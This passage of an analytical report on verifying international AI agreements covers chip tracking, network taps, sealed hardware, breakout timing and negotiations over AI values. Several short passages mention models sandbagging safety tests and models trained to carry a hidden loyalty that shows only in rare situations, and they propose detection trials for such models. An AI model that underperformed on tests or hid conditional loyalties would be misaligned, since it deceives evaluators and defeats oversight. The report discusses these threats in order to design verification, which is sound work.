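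Limits on uses are harder to check because the same chips can answer customers' questions or plan a cyberattack. An inspector has to know what the chips are computing as well as how many there are. The promise Bessent described in November, to keep humans involved in major military operations, is also hard to check. A log could record that an officer approved a strike, but not whether the officer had time to think about it.

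With safety testing, the rival also has to know that the tested model is the one in use and that the tests brought out its full ability. A model can perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even a confirmed test score doesn't prove that the test measures the danger that worries governments.

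Promises about a model's values are the hardest to check, because tests only sample its behaviour. Developers could train a model to follow the agreed values in every situation inspectors are likely to test, but to favour their own government in a rare situation such as a war. They could also adjust the model after the inspectors left, which takes far less computing power than building one. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the data used for such adjustments, but their methods are designed for projects that occupy thousands of chips for months, so they could miss a small adjustment.

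AI weapons are an exception to this ranking. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed rules for weapons would be only partly verifiable even after five years of serious effort, because weapons move around and armed forces guard their secrets.

### Finding the chips

The best place to start counting chips is the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Governments could give each new chip a number and record every sale. Inspectors could then visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says such visits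 could begin immediately if governments allowed them.

Chips can also report where they are. A server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server.

Undeclared data centres are harder to find. A large one draws steady power and gives off heat that shows up in infrared satellite images. But so do other supercomputers, such as those that model the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. Software that analyses network traffic as well as power use has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their training. A cheat could also spread the work over many small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical.

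The AI Futures Project expects that inspectors could find all but 1.5 percent of existing chips, which looks optimistic. Factory records could make that rate realistic for new chips, but companies have already sold many chips without such tracking, and smugglers have moved some of them through third countries.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Employees often know what a data centre is used for, so they can report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes closer to ready than the other methods they studied, because the programmes need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation. If each person had a 1-in-500 chance of reporting it, a project with 1,000 staff would have an 86 percent chance of exposure, while one with 50 staff would have only about a 10 percent chance. Whistleblowers will therefore become less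 useful if AI takes over more of the research.

Inspectors can also check training records. A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a list of the data used. An inspector then chooses two copies, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the later one. This can confirm that a declared training run happened as described, but it can't rule out a second, undeclared run.

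To catch a second run, inspectors need to account for everything a data centre does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices called network taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of the passing data, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later ask for the original data and check it against the fingerprint. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that both countries then repeat samples of the work, each on computers it trusts, and compare the results.

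Taps on the outer cables would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Taps between the chips inside would reveal more but would have to handle far more data. Neither kind of tap helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft of the same scheme, leaves that problem to politics.

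Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing a particular violation, together they would have an 88 percent chance. But a cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of spotting a false record at a declared site and a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site, a cheat would build a hidden site.

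### Sealed chips that report on themselves

The most ambitious proposal is to build monitoring into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This processor could count the chip's operations, keep fingerprints of the training data, and produce signed statements that a rival could check without seeing the model. Breaking into the case would erase the device's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

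*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two ways to use these chips. Under a verification agreement, the chips only provide evidence, and governments decide how to respond to violations. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size before it has passed safety checks. All the major governments would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, but a majority could extend it, so no single government could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

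Each power would also need to trust the hardware. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards, and a Chinese official might suspect the same of an American guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each enclosure, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 10 percent chance if there were 100. A single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

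Aarne and Petrie argue that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest gain in its chance of winning the race. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of either defeat or catastrophe at 0. Let V be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and f the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting when

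V × (1 − d) × f < 1.

If V is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as f is below 74 percent. If V is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. If d is above 1 − 1/V, or 33 percent when V is 1.5, defection never pays. (Aarne and Petrie give this last cutoff as 1/V, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

They concede that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than to an uncontrolled AI. If defeat by a rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first example falls from 74 to about 68 percent, so their model makes agreements look somewhat safer than they are.

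Aarne and Petrie expect verification agreements to be more stable than rulesets because when one side breaks a verification agreement, the other can resume its own work at once. Under a ruleset, a government that secretly found a way around the rules could gain a lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. But a verification agreement can also collapse suddenly, because both sides still have large numbers of unrestricted chips. If a few hours of cheating could bring victory, rulesets would be safer, though Aarne and Petrie don't find that plausible at present.

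### What is ready and what would take years

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify that data centres were following rules about what they compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The main surveys and proposals broadly agree on which verification methods are closest to being usable.

| Method | Readiness | Estimated time or cost |
|---|---|---|
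| Inspections of declared sites | Usable now, with access | Needs many inspectors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Close to ready | Little preparation |
| Power monitoring | Usable now to find large sites | Error rates unknown |
| Timed location checks | Needs engineering but no basic research | Under $1 million over several years |
| Network taps and other devices outside the chip | Needs development and testing | Perhaps several months for the first devices, longer for a full system |
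| Operation counters and guarantee processors on chips | No working prototype | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |

The last row adds up to between five and a half and eight years. Ansari's main worry is that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. These methods also depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may not last. The estimates are uncertain, since many come from people who want governments to adopt these methods, and Baker and colleagues issued theirs as a working paper before peer review.

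Unless a government can check its own companies, it can't credibly promise a rival that they are keeping a treaty. Governments have done little to prepare for such checks. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's. China has more regulation but no single specialised agency.

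Pressure to prepare is growing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US to use its AI dialogue with China to develop verification methods. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which calls for more research and testing before the two countries choose practical arrangements.

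### How inspections can help an enemy

In the 1990s, American spies worked undercover among the United Nations inspectors looking for Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq had complained of this for years before the United States and Britain bombed the country in December 1998. A government that lets inspectors into its data centres would run a similar risk. Inspectors could learn the chip layout, where the power lines enter or how the guards work, all of which would help a rival sabotage the site or copy its design.

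The United States and the Soviet Union first avoided this problem by checking from a distance. Under the SALT agreement of 1972, they froze their numbers of missile launchers and counted them by satellite. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers. But a satellite image of a silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, and both countries soon put several warheads on each missile. Satellite images of data centres also don't show what is inside them.

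The START treaty of 1991 added on-site inspections. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, while covers hid the warheads' design. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods (2026) proposes similar visits to count AI chips and look for signs of tampering.

Software can serve some of the same purpose as those covers. Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes how one country can run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. Harack and colleagues propose running such tests in a neutral data centre that both countries help to build and guard. Each country would bring encrypted data, and the fingerprints recorded earlier would show that the data was genuine. This would only reduce the problem, because both countries would still have to trust the building, its computers and the test.

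How much doubt to accept is also a political choice. In the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number came from a seismologist, according to War on the Rocks. The governments settled for a treaty that excluded underground tests, which were the hardest to check. AI negotiators might similarly agree to limit huge training runs without restricting smaller ones.

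### A missed programme and a caught one

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament. Most of this work is checking that nuclear material is where governments say it is.

Inspections that covered only declared nuclear material failed to expose Iraq's weapons programme. During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and accounted for the declared material, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings there and at secret sites. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. It later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work.

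In 1992, inspectors caught North Korea in a lie. The government had said that it separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the mix of radioactive elements in samples from the site indicated that it had done so several times.

AI inspectors can't rely on chemical evidence in this way. A chip that finished a forbidden calculation last year looks like any other chip, and its owner can delete the files. Inspectors therefore need taps or sealed processors that record calculations as they happen.

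### Punishing a cheat without a world government

North Korea continued its nuclear weapons program after it was caught violating its commitments. It refused further inspections, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can only report violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. Reporting violations to the Council would therefore fail against the leading AI powers, and the other parties to an agreement would have to enforce it themselves.

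The simplest response to a violation is for the other governments to stop complying too. This needs no court, and a government that fears falling behind will want to do it anyway. But it destroys the agreement, so it is a poor answer to a small or doubtful breach. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government caught in a minor violation could accept stricter inspections for a while to win back trust. The parties could also agree in advance to treat a refused inspection as a violation, so that no government gained by keeping inspectors out.

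If one party cheated, the others could punish it without ending the deal by refusing to sell it chips or rent it computing power. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence runs out. However, many states would refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. These measures would also have the least effect on the strongest powers. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind.

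Members could also suspend benefits to a country that broke the rules. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA and the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban both help their members with peaceful technology. An AI agreement could similarly offer shared models and computing power. The threat of losing them might deter a middle power from cheating, but a country that expected to win the AI race would have little need for them.

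Most treaties also let members leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which gives the others time to react. An AI agreement could require longer notice and keep inspectors in place until the notice period ended, though a government that had decided to race might expel them. The threat of sabotage backs up all these measures, and AI systems that enforce treaties themselves may one day do so too.

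### Detection time against breakout time

These responses work only if they come before the violator has secured its advantage. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of enough separated plutonium for a bomb within about a month, because a state might need only weeks to turn it into weapon parts. An AI agreement needs a similar deadline for detection, based on how quickly a state could gain from cheating.

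Suppose that training a model powerful enough to upset the balance of power takes 100,000 chips six months, or 600,000 chip-months. A government with 20,000 hidden chips would need 30 months. Suppose also that inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding the site in any month, and that the rival needs three months to respond. The inspectors would then have a 94 percent chance of finding the site in the first 27 months, while the rival still has time to respond.

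Better training methods shorten the time available. At the slowest estimated rate that Barnett cited, the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose also that a cheat has an even chance of winning the race that follows if its rival responds in time, and a 90 percent chance if the rival responds too late.

| When the secret project starts | Time it needs | Chance of discovery in time | Cheat's chance of winning |
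|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 months | 94% | 52% |
| In one year | 10 months | 52% | 69% |
| In two years | 3.3 months | 3% | 89% |

Under Aarne and Petrie's 74 percent limit, the agreement would deter a project that started now or in a year, but not one that started in two years. Inspections that work well at first can therefore become almost useless even if nobody weakens them. If closer tracking meant the government could hide only 5,000 chips, the project in the last row would need 13 months, inspectors would have a 66 percent chance of finding it in time, and the agreement would deter it.

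A government could also break away openly. If it expelled the inspectors and used 500,000 declared chips, it could finish its project in about five weeks. Its rival would know at once, but a response that took three months would come far too late. The rival would need chips and staff ready to restart its own project within days. Keeping them ready makes an agreement safer, but it also makes a sudden race easier.

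### Demonstrations that would show whether verification works

Baker and colleagues call for trials in which experts try to defeat the proposed systems. The most useful trial would take place in a large working data centre with taps and power meters. One team would secretly run forbidden training in some months and only permitted work in others, and a team of inspectors would have to identify the months with forbidden training. If the inspectors caught 59 forbidden runs in a row, they could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 95 percent of similar runs. They would also have to report how often they accused an honest operator.

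Most proposals are weakest at detecting hidden chips. A friendly country could test this by hiding a known number of chips and letting foreign inspectors look for them, using only the records and access a treaty would provide. Sealed processors need a different test, in which American and Chinese engineers each try to open the other side's devices without leaving a trace.

To test whether promises about an AI system's values can be checked, engineers could train a group of models and give some of them a hidden loyalty to one government. Auditors from another country would then try to identify those models. If the auditors did no better than chance even with full access to the models and their training data, negotiators would know that inspections could not yet verify such promises.

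## Whether differences over AI values can be settled by compromise

Governments have to agree on what to promise about an AI system's values before inspectors can check whether they keep the promise. Values look harder to divide than land or money. Two governments that dispute a valley can draw a border through it, and two that want tariffs of 10 and 20 percent can settle on 15. A compromise is less obvious when one government wants a chatbot to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests and the other wants it to refuse.

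### Trading one concern for another

Governments that disagree about several things rarely care about all of them equally, so each can give way on what matters less to it. The two powers in the following example are hypothetical.

Power A wants every government to control what AI models may output on its own territory, while Power B wants foreign models to reach users unfiltered. B also wants strict limits on AI agents that act across borders, and A wants loose ones. A gives content a weight of 0.8 and agents a weight of 0.2, while B gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

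If A and B meet halfway on both issues, each scores 0.5. If B accepts A's terms on content and A accepts B's terms on agents, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7. Both do better without changing their minds about free speech.

The trade is also easier to keep, because each power gives up what it values least. Suppose each would score 0.3 without a deal and 1 if it cheated and got its way on everything. By the test in the first section, meeting halfway holds only if both powers have a discount factor of at least 0.71. The trade holds if A's discount factor is at least 0.29 and B's is at least 0.43.

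### Why good trades still fail

The deal that gives A 0.8 and B 0.7 is one of many that beat meeting halfway. If B also concedes some ground on agents, A can reach 0.86 while B still gets 0.5. If A concedes some ground on content, B can reach 0.81 while A gets 0.5. These deals lie on the Pareto frontier, where one side can gain only if the other loses. Both powers want a deal on the frontier, but they disagree about which one.

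In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner found this kind of dispute throughout the history of international communications. States created common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle matters alone, and changed those rules as power shifted. They created no common rules for broadcasting into other countries or observing them by satellite, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles.

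Two radio stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so both need an agreement, but a country with a strong transmitter can broadcast abroad without anyone's permission. An AI agent that damages foreign networks is more like interference, at least if both sides have such agents, while a model that spreads unwelcome opinions is more like a foreign broadcast. If the comparison is right, rivals should agree on rules for agents sooner than on rules for content.

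Bluffing can also spoil a trade. Suppose negotiators look for an efficient deal that gives both powers the same score. If both are honest about their weights, each gets 0.73. If A pretends to care equally about content and agents, B has to compensate A for conceding something A cares little about. A's true score rises to 0.83 and B's falls to 0.58. If both powers pretend to care equally about everything, negotiators see no trade to make and may settle for 0.5 each.

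Fearon modeled in 1998 how long such a contest might last. Two states prefer different deals, and both hold out until one gives way. Suppose each state values its own preferred deal at 1 a year and its rival's preferred deal at 0, and loses 5 for every year without a deal. Both discount the future by 10 percent a year. If neither gives way at the start, they take a year on average to agree. The other delays below come from changing one value at a time in his formula.

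| Case | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 year |
| Both states discount the future by only 2 percent a year | 5 years |
| A year without a deal costs each state only 1 | 5 years |
| The proposals are closer, worth 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 0 | About 2 months |

The second row implies that a permanent settlement on AI's values would be harder to reach, because patient governments hold out for longer. Fearon found that states agree sooner when the benefits of cooperation will be short-lived. A text on AI values that expired after three years might therefore be much easier to negotiate than a permanent one.

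A government that can manage comfortably without a deal may also hold out just to prove it, so a long stalemate doesn't show that the two sides have nothing to agree on.

A government that wins this contest may still regret it, because lopsided deals are harder to enforce. Suppose a deal yields a total benefit of 1 a year, cheating brings 1.5 a year until the other side reacts, a collapsed deal costs 1 a year, and both states discount the future at 20 percent a year. By Fearon's formula, a state that receives half the benefit will keep the deal if its rival can detect and respond to cheating within about 4.6 years. For a state that receives only a fifth, that limit falls to about 3.3 years.

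### Issues that governments treat as indivisible

Fearon thought states could usually settle an issue in many ways, even when they talked as if only two outcomes were possible. For example, negotiators could apply a seemingly absolute demand for human control over weapons to some weapons and not others, or specify how long an officer must have to decide. Leaders may avoid offering such compromises because they would have to persuade ministries and interest groups at home again each time.

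If an issue can't be divided, one side can concede it in return for something else, such as money, chips or a concession on another issue. This works better for interests than for principles. A president who dropped a demand for free expression in return for mineral exports would have trouble defending the bargain, however useful the minerals were.

Governments can also take turns. The international AI summits already work this way, since a different country hosts each one and leads the drafting of its declaration. Britain focused on the dangers of advanced models in 2023, and India on spreading AI's benefits in 2026. Taking turns works for agendas and chairmanships because a bad year does little lasting harm, but it would not work for control of a superintelligence, since whoever went first might never hand it over.

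The most promising way to handle differences over content is to let each government make the rules at home. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China asks states to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when supplying them with AI, according to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would follow the same principle by adapting one model into two national versions.

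Europeans once settled a much fiercer dispute over values in this way. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, princes in the Holy Roman Empire could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for their own territories, and subjects who objected could move away. The arrangement helped prevent a general religious war in the Empire for about 60 years. But it left out the Calvinists, and the two sides disagreed about what should happen when a Catholic bishop who ruled a territory became Protestant. Both problems contributed to the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618.

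AI would make such borders harder to enforce. People can download an open-weight model from abroad, and an agent can cross a border without anyone noticing. Separate jurisdictions would therefore need to agree on what may cross between them.

### What governments signed at the AI summits

The 2023 Bletchley Park declaration had 28 backers, including the United States, China, India and the European Union. Natorski notes that it balanced praise for AI's "enormous global opportunities" with a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A government could sign because of either the opportunities or the harm, and the declaration set no limit on any model.

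In Paris in February 2025, more than 60 countries, including China, India and Brazil, endorsed a statement on AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Natorski attributes the refusals to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. These words committed nobody to anything specific, which shows that even weak language can divide governments when some of them associate it with a political programme they reject.

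A year later the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described as built on principles of inclusive, human-centred AI. China, Russia, Britain and the European Union also signed (ThePrint, 2026). The first count was 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later put the total at 91.

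Agreement was probably easier because the text contained only voluntary initiatives, emphasised respect for national sovereignty and concentrated on less divisive subjects. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the meeting as a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley, but discussion of catastrophic risk, the reason for the first summit, had receded.

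### Resolutions and votes at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly. The American one dealt with safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one with helping countries build the skills and infrastructure to use it. The early sponsors were mostly richer countries for the American text and developing countries for the Chinese one, but the Assembly adopted both without a vote.

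This looks like a small trade across issues, since each power let the other have a resolution on its favourite subject. Neither had to give up much. Natorski cites a legal commentary warning that states could opt out of the American resolution by pointing to their own national strategies. Governments included a similar reservation in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology from the same year, which they are to carry out while "respecting national policies and priorities".

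The General Assembly has since created an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Neither requires members to agree on values first. The panel could eventually help with the disagreements about basic facts that Chatham House described, though it can't decide how much risk a country should accept.

In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft resolution about AI and development. The draft supported the panel and the dialogue and excluded military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47 abstentions, and Russian media reported 42. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

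The draft's sponsors included Belarus and North Korea, yet it called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. Wording that the North Korean government was willing to sponsor can't require much of that government. The rights wording also doesn't seem to have caused the dispute.

The two sides gave different accounts of what divided them. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a Russian diplomat who said Western governments had used pretexts to delay decisions and had resisted sharing technology. The draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. According to EconoTimes, the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt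 to influence a separate UN process before talks there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural.

Both accounts may be partly true, since a government that dislikes a demand for technology may find it easier to object to the procedure than to the demand itself. The abstentions are harder to explain as a contest between two camps. Zambia, which leads a UN group on AI capacity-building together with China, abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to attend the next global dialogue.

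### Declarations on military AI

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It began with 47 endorsements and had 58 by the end of 2024. Washington avoided a long argument over the text by starting with willing partners and recruiting others later. But China and Russia did not endorse the declaration, so it is little evidence of what rivals could accept from each other.

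The Netherlands and South Korea led a broader series of meetings, known as REAIM, and around 80 countries sent delegations. China endorsed the call to action from the first meeting, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in 2024. These declarations endorse human control over critical military technology, according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article by the head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The article also describes international efforts on AI so far as mostly disjointed.

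Support is wider at the United Nations, where 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Most of those states are unlikely to build the most advanced of these weapons, so they give up less by voting for the resolution than the United States, China or Russia would.

The main texts compare as follows.

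| Text | Support | Refusal or opposition | What made it easier to accept | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 backers, including the US, China and the EU | No leading AI power | Risks and benefits side by side | Limits on models |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 60 countries, including China and India | US, Britain | Broad principles | Binding duties |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 endorsements, including the US, China and Russia | No leading AI power | Voluntary steps and respect for sovereignty | Concrete commitments |
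| American and Chinese UN resolutions, 2024 | The whole Assembly | Nobody forced a vote | Deference to national policies | Enforceable duties |
| Russian UN draft, 2026 | 79 votes | 57 votes, including the US and EU states | Exclusion of military uses | Military AI |
| American military declaration, 2023 | 58 states by the end of 2024 | China and Russia did not endorse it | Willing partners first | A ban on any weapon |

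### Do governments agree about the gravest risks?

Some observers think governments already agree about the worst dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece about a Strategic Foresight Group report, lists four that appear in many countries' policies: AI-driven cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems their operators can't control.

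According to the piece, governments are also choosing similar ways to identify the models that need most attention. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese technical framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress all use thresholds near 10²⁶ calculations, counted over a model's whole training. Doing that many would take about a month on 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

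The piece finds similar overlap on testing and accidents. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia call for models to be tested for extreme risks before release. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, and New York has chosen a deadline of about 72 hours for such reports. Chinese frameworks also require fast reporting.

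This overlap is useful but limited. The same threshold can trigger different duties, and the American testing scheme explicitly rules out licensing. The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure the others use. Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cited, after three years developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using less than 4 × 10²⁴. The Strategic Foresight Group accepts that governments would have to keep revising the threshold.

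Manipulation is the weakest item on the list, because governments disagree about what it means. An American official might call it manipulation when a Chinese chatbot repeats Communist Party narratives, while a Chinese official might say the same of an American chatbot that criticises the party. Pathogens and attacks on power grids don't raise this problem, so a first agreement could cover them and leave manipulation out.

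### Compromise or vagueness?

When a government compromises, it changes a law, shares something it would rather keep, or stops a project it would otherwise continue. Hardly any of the texts above required that. Nobody had to alter a model to comply with the Bletchley or New Delhi declarations, and reservations about national policy weakened the UN resolutions.

The agreement on grave risks isn't much of a compromise either. Governments that each fear engineered pathogens can adopt similar precautions without conceding anything, which Keohane would call harmony rather than cooperation. This makes the precautions more durable, but it doesn't show that governments could settle a question when they want different things. The two UN resolutions of 2024 come closest to a real exchange of concessions, but the stakes were low.

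Fearon expected that when governments doubt they could enforce an agreement, they would discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign something vague, or not bargain at all. Inspectors can't yet check promises about a model's values, so his theory helps explain why declarations about those values are vague. If this explanation is right, better verification might do more for compromise over values than better drafting. The theory also allows for a less hopeful explanation, that the powers expect to win more by waiting.

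Vague texts can still matter later. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states traded concessions on different issues. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, and Western governments wanted commitments on human rights. The act was not legally binding, and Soviet leaders probably expected little trouble from its promises on rights. But dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups that quoted those promises back to their governments. The text helped them argue their case but did not protect them, and the police jailed many of them. Citizens could use a declaration on AI and human rights in the same way if it were specific enough to show that a government had broken it.

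### Rights that governments should not trade

The scores of 0.8 and 0.7 in the illustrative trade measure what two governments want, and leave out the people in A who would live with censored AI. Critics of such bargains argue that some rights, such as the freedom to criticise a government or to worship without surveillance, should not be traded, and that B has no right to give away what belongs to A's citizens. They also worry that a government that gives up a right in return for a large enough concession shows its rivals that it would trade away its other principles too.

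The usual reply is that countries can coexist without endorsing each other's values. Refusing the deal would not have given A's citizens free speech, and it would have left everyone in more danger from uncontrolled agents. The United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while broadcasting into it and protesting its imprisonment of dissidents. B could likewise accept that A makes its own rules for AI and still condemn those rules.

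This reply applies to an agreement to leave a rival alone, but not to an agreement to help it. B could promise not to retaliate against A's censorship and stay largely uninvolved in it. But if B's companies had to build the censored models or hand over the names of users who asked forbidden questions, B would be taking part in the censorship. Negotiators who want to respect rights could therefore accept terms that limit interference and refuse terms that require assistance. Some cases remain difficult, such as when a government uses AI to track exiles, because a host country that leaves that government alone fails to protect people on its own territory.

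AI weakens the reply in another way. People who accepted coexistence with the Soviet Union could hope that it would change, and it did. A government whose AI systems can watch every citizen and identify every organiser might never face pressure to change, so leaving it alone could mean accepting its rule permanently. That would be much worse than tolerating it for a time. Supporters of coexistence can answer that an AI war or race might be worse for the same citizens, but that depends on how likely a race is to end in disaster.

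Governments outside the West also have positions they won't trade away. In the debate on the Russian draft, Cuba said that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Many of these governments regard access to technology as a matter of justice, and they may find Western objections to sharing it as hard to accept as Western governments find censorship.

Two governments that each refuse to compromise on an issue can still reach a deal if the issues are different. In the example, A can insist on full control of content and B on strict limits for agents, and the trade still gives them 0.8 and 0.7. They cannot trade if both refuse to compromise on the same question. Taiwan's language model could become such a case, since Beijing might see it as a challenge to its sovereignty, while Taipei sees it as protection from Chinese influence. Since 1972, Washington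 and Beijing have handled the larger question of Taiwan's status with deliberately ambiguous wording, which has left the question unsettled but let them deal with each other on other subjects.
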